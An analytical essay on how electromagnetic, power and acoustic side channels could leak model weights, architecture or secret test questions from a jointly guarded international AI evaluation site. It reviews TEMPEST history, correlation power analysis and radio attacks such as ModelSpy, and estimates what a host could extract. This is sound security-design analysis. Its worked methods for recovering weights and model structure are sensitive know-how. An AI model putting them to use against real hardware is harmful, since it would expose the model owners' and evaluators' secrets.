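# Electromagnetic, power and acoustic leakage from jointly guarded AI evaluation hardware

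## Who shares the test site and what each side wants kept secret

A working computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and the current it draws varies with its work. Any of these by-products that carries information about the computation is called an emanation, and a route by which an observer can learn a secret from an emanation is called a side channel. Military agencies have worried about side channels since the 1940s, mostly because of cipher machines. The same worry now applies to sites that have been proposed but not yet built, where two rival states would test one side's AI model with the other side's secret questions, on machines that both guard.

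Such a site involves three roles. The model owner owns the model under test and wants to keep its weights secret. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them has the model. The test owner supplies the test items, each a question or task with its expected answer, and wants to keep them secret. The host supplies the building, electricity and cooling. The model owner, the test owner or a third party can be the host.

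Model owners rarely share their weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. They attribute this reluctance to the money invested in the weights, intellectual property, and the harm a capable model could do in other hands.

The test owner, in turn, wants to keep the questions secret from the model owner. Once the model owner has seen them, the questions can end up in the next round of training, by design or by accident, and after that a good score may only show that the model has met the answers before. Accidents seem to be common. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for roughly half of 31 models. Between states, a hard question about pathogens or cyberattacks also reveals some of what its author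 knows.

A cooperative version of this exercise has already taken place. Trask and colleagues, most of them at Google or the non-profit OpenMined, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave, a protected environment on a processor that keeps its memory encrypted against the machine's operator. They tested it on part of a private set of safety prompts, using only prompts that no model had ever processed. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, handled the encryption of the prompts and graded the outputs. The machines stood in Google's cloud, so Google was both model owner and host, and its services also signed and verified the report identifying the software that was running. AVERI accepted this arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all of Google's code. Two organisations on good terms can accept such terms, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China doing so.

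### Why rival states would want a shared site

The case for a shared test site comes from arms control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that a state may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. One rule they consider would require developers to test how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to address any unmanageable risk before releasing it at scale. Someone has to run those tests on the real model, and the results have to convince a government that did not build the model.

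*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, gives a detailed design built around a "neutral mutually verified data centre". The parties build, maintain and secure this data centre together to run computations on data that neither side gets to see. The model owner first runs its model at home, in a data centre that the other side has inspected. Equipment there issues cryptographic commitments, short strings that pin down a piece of data without revealing it. The model owner later brings the data itself into the neutral data centre, where the commitments prove that it is the same data, and the test owner's secret tests run on it. Both sides learn the result, and the operators then delete the sensitive data in a way both can check.

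The two sides also share physical control of the building, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device inside that can hold data, in case someone attacks the building.

It is unclear how close this is to being practical. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once, but they say the main technical barriers are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They consider the feasibility of such a site a major crux for AI verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts a similar "mutually trusted data center" one to six years away. It adds that states with enough political will could make up for weak chip security by cruder means, such as on-site staff who have little contact with the outside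 world.

Baker and colleagues describe a smaller, related arrangement called the trusted cluster. The test owner supplies, secures and operates the chips. Someone the model owner trusts manages an "outer room" around them, limits what information leaves and checks staff on their way out.

Both groups noticed that information could leak without passing through a door or a data cable. Baker and colleagues name wires and electromagnetic waves, and remark that blocking the waves may take a large Faraday cage, a closed metal enclosure. Harack and colleagues list power use, electromagnetic and thermal signals, sound and vibration as possible paths for a breach. They warn that stopping all meaningful electromagnetic signals is much harder than cutting a building's cables. They also see a use for the same measurements, since a power meter on a rack can help confirm that the machines are doing what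 the model owner declared. Both sides therefore have a reason to want such readings despite the risk of leaks. Harack and colleagues say that all these channels still need extensive practical work.

### What joint custody removes and what it leaves with the host

Under joint custody, neither side can reach the hardware without the other present. This removes the most direct attacks, because nobody can open a machine alone, hold a probe against a chip, clip an analyser onto the lines between a processor and its memory, or walk the aisles without an escort. Harack and colleagues point to long practice in nuclear arms control with inspecting and monitoring buildings, equipment and staff. Equipment deliberately altered to transmit secrets is a separate danger, which the two sides have to address by inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś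 and colleagues, 2026) also leaves this danger to physical monitoring.

The guard ends at the edge of the guarded area, though, and a data centre needs a good deal from beyond it. The host still holds:

- the walls, floors and roof, including the faces that the guards cannot see and whatever runs inside them;
- the substation and the power feed, which carry all the current that the machines draw;
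- the chilled water that takes the heat away, along with the metal pipes it runs in;
- the adjoining rooms, above and below as well as to the sides;
- the land outside the fence.

The host can work in any of these places without a disguise, because electricity meters are normal in a substation and maintenance crews are normal in a plant room. Harack and colleagues make the same point about states, which can limit the people and equipment entering a facility on their territory and monitor the signals leaving it, even when foreigners control the inside. They compare such a facility to an embassy, which its own government defends on another state's territory.

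### The three hosting arrangements

The choice of host decides whose secrets lie within reach of whose instruments.

**When the model owner hosts the test**, the weights stay on its premises and the evaluator brings in the test items. The questions must stay hidden from the owner, which also runs the power supply and cooling. Google's pilot used this arrangement.

When the test owner hosts the evaluation, the model owner has to load its weights, which are its most valuable property, onto machines in a building that the test owner or its contractor built and maintains.

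**Neutral host.** Each side brings its secrets into a building that belongs to neither. Harack and colleagues divide neutrality into two questions, who controls the site and whose territory it stands on. They prefer mutual control inside the site and a host state that leans towards neither party. They also suggest building several such sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening to shut one down.

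Different parties can supply the building and the chips. In a trusted cluster, the test owner could provide every machine and still depend on the model owner for the building and electricity. The building matters most for leakage from honest equipment, because an observer can set up instruments there without the guards' permission.

### TEMPEST, from teleprinters to computer screens

TEMPEST is the American and NATO name for the study and control of emanations that reveal secrets. It began as a classified US cover name, and according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* it now refers both to the threat and to the standards that guard against it. The best-known account of its origins is NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified article that Jeffrey Friedman wrote for an agency journal in 1972 (Schneier 2009, *The Discovery of TEMPEST*). During the Second World War the US Army and Navy enciphered teleprinter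 traffic with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and found he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted this would work in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from an Army cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the plain text. Bell then built a mixer with shielding and filters, but it trapped heat and was hard to service. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. After the war the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA read plain text from the same model of mixer about a quarter of a mile down its signal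 line.

American cryptographers then tested their other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. On machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line shifted with the number of rotors in motion. Ordinary microphones could record a machine's sound well enough to exploit it, though usually only from the same room. NSA said that radiated signals could be picked up half a mile or more away in some cases, and signals carried by power lines, telephone lines or water pipes a mile or more away. Little of this reached the public until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck published a demonstration that an eavesdropper outside a building could rebuild the picture on a computer screen from the radio waves it gave off. IEEE gives a range of up to one kilometre for the cathode-ray screens of that era, and says that flat panels and fast digital connections carry similar risks at other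 frequencies. None of these ranges transfers directly to an AI server, because it performs enormous numbers of multiplications, many of them at once, while teleprinters and screens handle text in a fairly regular, predictable way.

### Why encrypted memory and attestation do not stop emanations

The Google pilot relied on encrypted memory and attestation, but neither stops the hardware from leaking signals while it computes. With encrypted memory, the processor encrypts everything it stores outside itself, using a key that sits in hardware registers no software can read, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the processor decrypts data from memory, works on it in unencrypted form, and encrypts the result on the way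 out. While it works, its circuits switch in patterns that depend on the real weights and questions, and that switching draws current and emits electromagnetic radiation however well the memory is encrypted. Attestation is a signed report from the chip on which software it has loaded, which each side can check before sending anything secret. It covers the chip and its software but not the power feed or the room next door, and *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that it does not even identify the operator who houses the machine.

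Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe encryption on the paths into and out of NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They promise protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted into the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine, but list sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. On the older Hopper generation, data crosses between the GPUs of an eight-GPU machine unencrypted. NVIDIA also switches off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode, because an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A meter on the power feed may support similar inferences, and no setting on the chip can switch off the meter. ANSSI advises customers who fear targeted attacks by the operator to find an operator they trust or to run their own hardware behind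 physical protection. Rival states negotiating over a shared site have already ruled out relying on a trusted operator, and joint custody gives them physical protection only within the guarded area.

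## How a computation produces a signal that can be read outside

A processor stores each bit of data as a high or low voltage in a tiny circuit. In CMOS, the technology behind nearly all modern chips, a circuit ideally draws current only when its bit changes. A clock, which is a regular electrical pulse, sets the moments when bits can change, and in a fast AI chip it may tick more than two billion times a second. Each bit that changes on a tick draws a small pulse of current, so the total current on that tick depends on how many bits change, and therefore on the data.

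A changing current also creates an electromagnetic field. Each component emits its own field, while a meter on the power line measures only the sum of all the currents. *The EM Side–Channel(s)*, by Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues, argues that this makes the fields more revealing than the power line. But the fields are faint. To record them directly, an observer may need to hold a tiny probe against the chip, sometimes with the chip's packaging cut away, and joint custody rules that out. Someone in the next room has to rely on stronger signals that unintentionally carry the same information.

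### How a strong signal picks up a faint one

A computer produces many strong, regular signals, including those from its clock and from its voltage regulators, which switch on and off rapidly to step the supply voltage down to what the chips need. When the circuits that handle data draw more current, one of these regular signals, called the carrier, may grow slightly stronger or weaker. Engineers call this amplitude modulation, and AM radio stations do it on purpose.

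Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, write the signal from a GPU as

s(t) = A(t)cos(2πft + φ)

Here t is time, f is the carrier's frequency and φ is its phase, the point in its cycle where the wave starts. The NVIDIA RTX 4090 that was measured had a carrier frequency of 2,565 MHz. In this model, only A(t), the strength of the carrier, depends on what the chip computes. It varies with the switching on the chip and so with the data. A receiver tuned to f removes the cosine and records A(t) over time, producing a recording called a trace.

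This saves the observer a lot of money, because sampling a signal above 2,000 MHz directly requires a very expensive oscilloscope. Horvath and colleagues used a software-defined radio with a bandwidth of 2 MHz. That bandwidth limits the time resolution to roughly half a microsecond, during which the GPU's clock ticks nearly 1,300 times, so each reading blends many steps of the computation.

Modulation can greatly change what an observer sees. Agrawal and colleagues programmed a smart card to repeat a 13-step loop and placed a probe near its chip. The loop was visible in the direct signal only when they plotted the frequencies on a logarithmic scale. They then kept the same probe in the same place and tuned a receiver to 150.88 MHz, 41 times the card's clock frequency, and the loop was clearly visible. The sharp edges of clock pulses produce weaker copies of the signal at multiples of the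 clock frequency, and some of these copies fall in quieter parts of the radio spectrum.

Data can also shift a carrier's timing. The same smart card had a variable internal clock to make eavesdropping harder, but the clock ran slightly slower when the last bit of a certain byte was 1, so it leaked information about that bit.

Which carriers matter most in a full-sized computer? Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, searched several machines for radio signals that changed with the machine's activity. The strongest came from three sources:

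- voltage regulators, usually switching between 200,000 and 500,000 times a second;
- memory refresh, the regular rewriting that stops memory chips from losing their contents;
- the clocks that drive the memory.

The regulators for the processor cores, the memory and the memory controller often ran at different frequencies, so an observer could follow each part's power use separately. A 2,565 MHz chip completes about 8,500 cycles in the time a regulator switching 300,000 times a second completes one. The regulator's signal can therefore show how hard the chip is working, but probably not the result of a single multiplication.

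The processor clock is a better candidate than the memory clock for revealing the numbers being processed, but the evidence is mixed. Callan and colleagues found only weak signals from processor clocks, and these did not vary with processor activity. Horvath and colleagues found traces of the weights on their GPU's core clock. They chose that clock because it is closer to the arithmetic, even though the memory clock radiated much more strongly. An observer may therefore have to choose between a strong signal about general activity and a weak one about the numbers.

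### Near field, far field and cables

The near field is the region close to the source, where a probe can pick up fine detail. Only radiated waves reach the far field, which lies beyond it. Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017) needed a separate model of how signals spread in each region in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*.

A common formula puts the start of the far field at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of 12 cm, Horvath and colleagues get about 1 cm. They warn that the chip itself may not be the radiating part. If a 30 cm circuit board were the antenna, the formula would give 1.5 metres. In either case, an antenna in the next room or outside the fence is in the far field for signals at this wavelength. The low-frequency signals from voltage regulators have wavelengths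 of around a kilometre, so a whole building can lie within one wavelength, and the formula is a poor guide for these signals.

Signals also leave a device through metal, which is called conducted leakage. Agrawal and colleagues describe faint currents on every conducting surface or line attached to a device, sometimes on top of much larger intended currents. On a smart card's power line, they found a modulated carrier that clearly showed three rounds of encryption. At a shared site, conducted leakage could follow the power feed or the cooling pipes out of the guarded area. A signal can also switch between conduction and radiation, for example by running along a cable and then radiating from it.

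### From bit flips to a secret number

To get from a trace to a secret, an observer needs a rule that connects data to power. Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, use the Hamming distance, which is the number of bits that differ between two values. If a storage cell on the chip holds 00001111 and the chip overwrites it with 00111100, four bits flip and the Hamming distance is 4. Their model is

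W = aH(D ⊕ R) + b

where W is the power, R is the old value, D is the new one, and H(D ⊕ R) counts the bits that differ. The number a says how much power each flip adds. Everything else the chip is doing goes into b, along with the noise. The model assumes that every flip costs the same, which is only roughly true, but it fitted the chips they tested well.

Correlation analysis uses this model to test guesses. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret 8-bit weight by inputs the observer knows, and writes each product into a cell that starts at zero. The weight has only 256 possible values. For each one, the observer works out what the products would be, counts the bits that would flip, and checks how closely those counts track the measured power. Here are two of the guesses, with invented readings:

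| Known input | Power reading | Flips if the weight is 3 | Flips if the weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | 59 | 6 | 4 |
| 43 | 19 | 2 | 6 |
| **Correlation with the readings** | | **0.997** | **−0.72** |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, so 3 is the far better guess. With only four readings, some wrong guesses would also match well by chance. A guess of 6 would tie with 3, because doubling a binary number shifts its digits without changing how many of them are 1s. Real networks add each product to a running total, and predicting the bit flips in that total can break the tie.

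Guesses that are almost right are a wider problem. In the simplest case that Brier and colleagues analyse, a guess with one wrong bit out of eight still reaches three-quarters of the right guess's correlation. With enough noise, the wrong guess can have the highest correlation, and the remedy is to collect more traces.

If the observer can predict only l of the m bits that are changing, the correlation is multiplied by √(l/m). Predicting 8 bits out of 8,000 would leave about 3% of the original correlation and require roughly a thousand times as many traces. This is a serious obstacle on a GPU, which does thousands of operations at once. But many of those operations use the same weight at the same moment, so Horvath and colleagues reduce the problem by adding together the bit flips they predict for those operations.

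The method also needs known inputs. *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, lists this as an assumption of every weight-recovery attack it covers (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024). At a shared site, the test owner knows the questions. If it is also the host, it has a place for its instruments too, but it does not know the numbers that a secret model converts the text into. The model owner knows the weights, so it could guess the words in a question and predict the flips that each guess would cause. A neutral host would normally know neither the questions nor the weights, so it would have the hardest job.

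### Averaging away the noise

The data-dependent part of a trace is usually much weaker than the noise. If the machine repeats exactly the same computation, the observer can reduce the noise by averaging the traces. The wanted signal is the same each time, while random noise raises some readings and lowers others, so it partly cancels. The remaining noise falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so 100 repeats cut it to a tenth and 10,000 cut it to a hundredth.

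Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, 2 million in all, which would cut random noise about 22-fold. They controlled the GPU and could repeat an input as often as they liked. An observer at a shared site would have only the repeats that the evaluation provided. A question may go through the model only once, but the model uses its weights for every question. Traces also have to line up, because averaging misaligned traces blurs the signal as well as the noise. A laboratory can ask the device's maker for a pulse that marks the start of each computation, but an observer outside the fence has to find the start from the signal itself.

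### A test for leakage, and why a pass proves little

Evaluators often want to know whether a device leaks at all, without trying every possible attack. Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, set out a simple way to check. The tester runs the device many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, mixing the two so that a slow change in temperature cannot pass for a difference between them. If the signal does not depend on the data, both groups should have the same average at every point in the trace. The tester compares them with

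t = (X_A − X_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

where X is the average of each group, S is its standard deviation (the spread of its readings) and N is its number of traces.

With large samples, t at a single point would go above 4.5 or below −4.5 by chance only about once in 100,000 tries. Goodwill and colleagues fail a device only if t crosses the same threshold at the same point in two separate sets of traces. In their trial, an unprotected smart card reached a t of 74.9, and four minutes of recording were enough to fail it. A chip with countermeasures never went above 3.94 in the tests they could run on it.

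The same test works on neural networks. Horvath and colleagues held a weight fixed in some runs and varied it in others, and the far-field traces from the two sets of runs differed.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a fail. As *Rosita++* (2021) explains, a pass means only that the test found no leak with those inputs and that number of traces. The score for a real leak grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a leak with a passing score of 2 at 100,000 traces would score about 6.3 at a million. An observer who records for longer than the tester did may therefore find a leak that the test missed.

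The 2016 edition of ISO 17825, the international standard built on the test, required 10,000 or 100,000 traces, depending on the security level. Whitnall and Oswald calculate in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that a tester would need nearly 52 million to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference one-thousandth the size of the spread in the readings. Leaks that small matter because researchers have broken protected chips using as many as 500 million traces. Whitnall and Oswald add that an attack can need fewer traces than the test, since an attacker can look for one specific weakness.

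The test can also miss leaks that appear only when several points in a trace are combined. *Rosita* (2019) notes that a fail gives little indication of whether anyone could exploit the leak. In its introduction, the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), rates the assurance it can give as low to medium and warns that attackers with more resources may still succeed against a device that passed. If two rival states used the test at a shared site, I expect they would argue over how many traces are enough, and the answer should depend on how long the host could record.

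### An upper limit on what an observer can learn

The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a result from the 1940s about communication over noisy channels, gives the most information that a band of frequencies can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the ceiling in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else in the recording. Horvath and colleagues used a 2 MHz band but give no signal-to-noise ratio. At an assumed ratio of −40 decibels, where the signal has one ten-thousandth of the power of the noise, the ceiling for that band is about 288 bits per second.

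At this rate, a 128-bit cryptographic key would take less than half a second. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) contrasts short, fixed-length keys with networks that have millions or billions of parameters. The largest models may have a trillion. A trillion 8-bit weights come to 8 trillion bits, which would take about 880 years at the same rate.

Test items are much smaller. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits. A set of 1,000 items with 200 tokens each is therefore 3.4 million bits, which would take about 3.3 hours to leak. Ordinary language is predictable, so both figures are probably lower in practice.

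These times depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Bandwidth | Signal-to-noise ratio | Ceiling (bits per second) | A trillion 8-bit weights | 1,000 test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MHz | −40 dB | 288 | 880 years | 3.3 hours |
| 2 MHz | −20 dB | 28,700 | 8.8 years | 2 minutes |
| 200 MHz | −20 dB | 2.9 million | 32 days | 1.2 seconds |

The 880-year figure should not reassure a model owner too much, because it assumes one narrow band and one antenna. A host could use several of each and also meter the power feed. A wider band helps only if the extra frequencies also carry signal. Averaging does not let the host exceed the ceiling, because 500 repeats improve the signal-to-noise ratio about 500-fold but take 500 times as long.

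In practice, an observer should learn much less than the upper limit allows. Reaching that limit takes a signal designed to carry information efficiently, but a computer that hasn't been rigged to transmit leaks by accident, and much of what it leaks is unrelated to the secret. The ratio between the two leak times is more reliable than either time, because under any of these assumptions the weights take more than two million times as long to leak as the questions.

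The questions are easier to protect in one respect, because they are exposed only while the model is working on them. At 288 bits per second, a 200-token question would take about 12 seconds to leak. A model that answers at once may finish sooner than that, but one that reasons for several minutes exposes the question throughout, because it uses the question for every token it writes.

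## Radio leakage measured across a room and through walls

An observer with a radio receiver a few metres from a desktop computer can work out the structure of the AI model running on its graphics card, and a concrete wall makes little difference. Researchers have shown this only for consumer cards, each running a fairly small model by itself. An evaluation site would use racks of server chips with much larger models split across them, and nobody appears to have published measurements of what leaks from such a rack.

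### Why graphics cards radiate so far

An AI model runs as a sequence of layers. For each layer, the GPU fetches weights and data from its memory, does the arithmetic and writes the results back. The amount and timing of this memory traffic depend on the layer's type and size. The traffic modulates the carriers from the memory clock and the voltage regulators, so a trace of either carrier rises and falls from layer to layer.

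*Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined six AMD and NVIDIA cards. The researchers could hardly detect the signal from the processor clock, but they often detected the memory clock from more than 6 metres away and through thick walls. These cards change their clock speeds with the workload to save power, and from those changes alone the researchers could identify which web page someone was opening, with up to 93.2% accuracy at 6 metres. Fixing the clock speed stopped that leak but exposed another, because the strength of the steady signal varied with memory traffic. This second leak matters more for AI, since a GPU running a model tends to settle at one memory speed. NVIDIA told the researchers that it was looking for ways to reduce emissions from future boards. AMD replied that it had found no effective fix.

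Legal limits on radio interference do little to prevent such leaks. They cap the energy at each frequency above 30 MHz, and many memory clocks would exceed the cap if they ran at a constant rate. Manufacturers therefore vary the rate slightly, which spreads the energy over a wider band without getting rid of it. An observer with an identical card can learn the pattern of variation and use it to undo the spreading.

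### From the power cable to the next room

Earlier attacks needed a sensor almost touching the machine. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The current in the cable drops sharply between the model's steps because the GPU's cores have to wait for each other. Software trained on such recordings correctly labelled 96.8% of the readings from an NVIDIA Titan V and recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. Joint custody would rule this method out because the magnetic field fades quickly with distance, so the sensor has to be close to the cable.

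Liang, Zhan and colleagues, in *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), moved the receiver 2 metres away and also tested it behind a 16 cm drywall partition. They recorded the memory signal of an NVIDIA RTX 2080 at around 1,700 MHz, corrected for the deliberate variation in its frequency, and identified the layers largely by eye. The signal from a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, began with tall spikes, followed by an arc and a gap. The length of each segment gave some indication of the layer's settings. In one case, doubling the number of filters from 32 to 64 lengthened the segment from about 14,200 samples to 27,500. Short layers produced similar signals, and very small images gave no usable pattern. Liang and colleagues called these results preliminary.

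### ModelSpy

*Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented by Xiao, Feng and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes ModelSpy, a system that does this automatically and from further away. Its receiver was a software-defined radio with a 5 GHz antenna, small enough to hide in a backpack. The memory clocks of all five test cards ran above 6 GHz, beyond the radio's range, but changes in memory traffic spread the signal so widely that the radio picked it up between 5 and 6 GHz. ModelSpy took 8 million samples a second, filtered out brief spikes and averaged the rest down to 10,000 a second.

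A neural network then turned each trace into a list of layers. It needed many training examples with every layer marked, and marking radio recordings by hand is slow. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained it first on logs of the GPU's memory reads and writes, which rise and fall much as the radio signal does. A standard profiling tool can record these logs and label the layers automatically. They used memory logs from 115,000 runs, then fine-tuned the network on 13,000 radio recordings. They tested it on another 13,000 recordings, from 260 model designs not included in its training data. All 141,000 runs were done on five NVIDIA consumer cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti.

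ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly 97.6% of the time, or 92.5% without the memory logs. The method of Maia and colleagues, retrained on the same radio recordings, identified layers correctly 87.1% of the time. ModelSpy also got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, such as filter size in an image model or the number of attention heads in a transformer, the design behind most language models. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

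The 97.6% is a share of time, so layers that run longer count for more. An observer would still have to make about one correction for every seven layers to get the true sequence, and one for every five in ResNet-101, a deep image model. These errors seem to have little effect on the accuracy of a rebuilt model. When Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four image models from the leaked structure and trained them on the original data, each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy.

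They tested walls, distance and interference on one card, the RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Layer type correct | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall, 1 m | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Wooden wall | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| Glass wall | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 2 m from the computer | 96.6% | 85.5% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m from the computer | 88.4% | 80.7% |
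| No wall, 5 m | 86.7% | 81.7% |

At 7 metres, accuracy for layers fell to 42.3%, and Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres. A dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres in a preliminary trial, so the limit depends on the antenna as well as the card. The wall tests appear to have used the default distance of 1 metre. If so, no test combined a wall with a long distance. A host could often put a receiver right behind the wall, but the machines may stand several metres from the wall.

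ModelSpy works best when it has been trained on the same hardware and software that the target uses. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of cards and tested it on another, average accuracy for layers fell to 70.5%. Training it on models run with PyTorch, a common software library, and testing it on models run with TensorFlow, another library, gave 66.9%, but training on both brought accuracy back up to 95.0%. A spy in a corridor may not know which card or library the target uses, but the host of a jointly guarded site probably would, because the two sides have to agree on hardware and software before either gets access. The host could then buy an identical machine and spend months training ModelSpy on it.

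### What the structure gives away

ModelSpy recovered the number, order, types and settings of the layers. It did not recover the weights or the inputs, and neither did the two earlier attacks. Maia and colleagues found that their signal changed with the size of the input but not with its values. Horvath and colleagues found far-field traces of weights, but they used a much finer measurement, made no more than a metre from the card.

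A rival would learn nothing new from a leak of the structure of a model with published weights, because anyone can look it up. The same usually applies to a model that a company has fine-tuned from one of these, since fine-tuning usually leaves the structure unchanged. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however, do not publish the structure of their leading models. From a leak of that structure, a rival state could learn which design choices had worked in expensive experiments, and roughly how large the model is and what it costs to run.

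Knowing the structure also makes it easier to attack the model. An attacker can train a stand-in with the same structure, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target model. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on small images, inputs designed this way fooled the target 54% of the time on average, compared with 31% for inputs designed using a mixture of common structures. They did not test this on language models. Knowing the structure also helps an observer recover the weights, since correlation analysis requires knowing which weights the chip is using at each moment.

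In Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, the security researcher Mehmet Sencan comments on a similar attack on Google chips. He says that anyone who runs a model on a server without physical security has to assume that its structure can leak. Guards provide physical security, but the wall tests suggest that the structure could still leak into adjoining rooms. This hardly matters if the model owner is the host, because the people with access to those rooms are its own staff. If the host is a neutral party or the test owner, the model owner could disclose the structure as part of the agreement. The structure would then no longer need protection, but disclosing it would help anyone trying to get the weights.

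### From one graphics card to a rack

The memory signal should be weaker from server accelerators than from the cards in the radio studies. Those cards used GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips around the processor. AI servers mostly use high-bandwidth memory, stacked next to the processor in the same package. Its shorter connections probably make poorer antennas, and an observer would have to search for the signal at different frequencies. A server's metal case and rack also block some radio waves, though less than a purpose-built shield.

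Changing the memory does not remove the leak altogether. The Titan V that Maia and colleagues tested used high-bandwidth memory, and they could still identify the layers of the neural network it was running from the power cable. Servers also need voltage regulators, which must deliver more current than those on a gaming card.

A rack also contains many more sources, with 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack of NVIDIA's GB300 design (Gigabyte, 2026). Maia and colleagues could record one GPU in a workstation with several, as long as the power cables were more than 7 mm apart. The signals mix when recorded from several metres away, which can help or hinder the observer, depending on how the GPUs share the work.

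**GPUs doing different things add noise.** If the rack runs several copies of the model, each answering different questions, their layers start at different times and the patterns blur together. The same happens if each GPU holds a different group of layers and all the GPUs work at once. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs, but leave this to future work. This would be hard in a rack, because at 5 GHz and from 5 metres away, a set of antennas one metre wide can only distinguish sources at least about 30 cm apart, and GPUs in a rack sit closer together than that.

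GPUs that work in step produce a stronger combined signal. Developers often split every layer of a large model across several GPUs, which then compute and pause together. Their carriers are not aligned, but their power still adds up, so the shared pattern of work and pauses stands out more against outside noise. In open air, received power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from 72 GPUs working in step would be as strong at 51 metres as the signal from one GPU is at 6 metres. This figure is idealised because it ignores all metal and walls and assumes that a server GPU radiates as much as a gaming card.

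Large batches, meaning large groups of inputs that the model processes together, also help the observer. Maia and colleagues found that as the batch grows, more of the GPU's cores are active and the signal gets stronger. Once all the cores are busy, a larger batch makes each layer run longer instead, which makes the layers easier to tell apart. ModelSpy's tests used batches of 64 to 784. An evaluation with thousands of questions would probably also use large batches to save time.

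Most language models consist of one block of layers stacked dozens of times, and the whole stack runs again for every token the model generates. Horvath and colleagues could see these separate passes in their far-field traces. ModelSpy had to consider about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences for a 100-layer network with five types of layer. But for a typical language model, the observer needs to find only the design of one block and the number of blocks, and can average thousands of nearly identical passes to do it.

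The faster a layer runs, the fewer samples an observer gets of it. In a 100-layer model generating 50 tokens a second, each layer lasts about 0.2 milliseconds, or two samples at ModelSpy's rate of 10,000 a second. A four-layer transformer in Xiao and colleagues' paper took about a quarter of a second, which gave some 600 samples per layer. An observer could keep more samples per second, but each would be noisier. Layers last longer when the model processes a long question or a large batch of questions, so its structure is probably most exposed then.

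The closest thing to evidence from full racks comes from radio astronomy, where GPU clusters process telescope data near very sensitive antennas. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020) describes that telescope's 256 GPU computers, housed in two shipping containers. Each container is lined with a metal enclosure that weakens radio waves by about 110 decibels, a factor of 100 billion. *Digital Signal Processing using Stream High Performance Computing* (2014) describes another telescope's single GPU rack, which sits in a shielded cabinet inside a shielded room. CHIME's successor will also keep its GPUs in a shielded container, according to *Overview of the Canadian Hydrogen Observatory and Radio Transient Detector (CHORD) Project* (2026). The engineers evidently expected GPU clusters to emit enough to spoil their observations. But telescopes pick up extremely faint signals, and the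 110-decibel figure measures how well the enclosures block radio waves, not what an eavesdropper could learn from the GPUs' emissions.

### Hiding the structure

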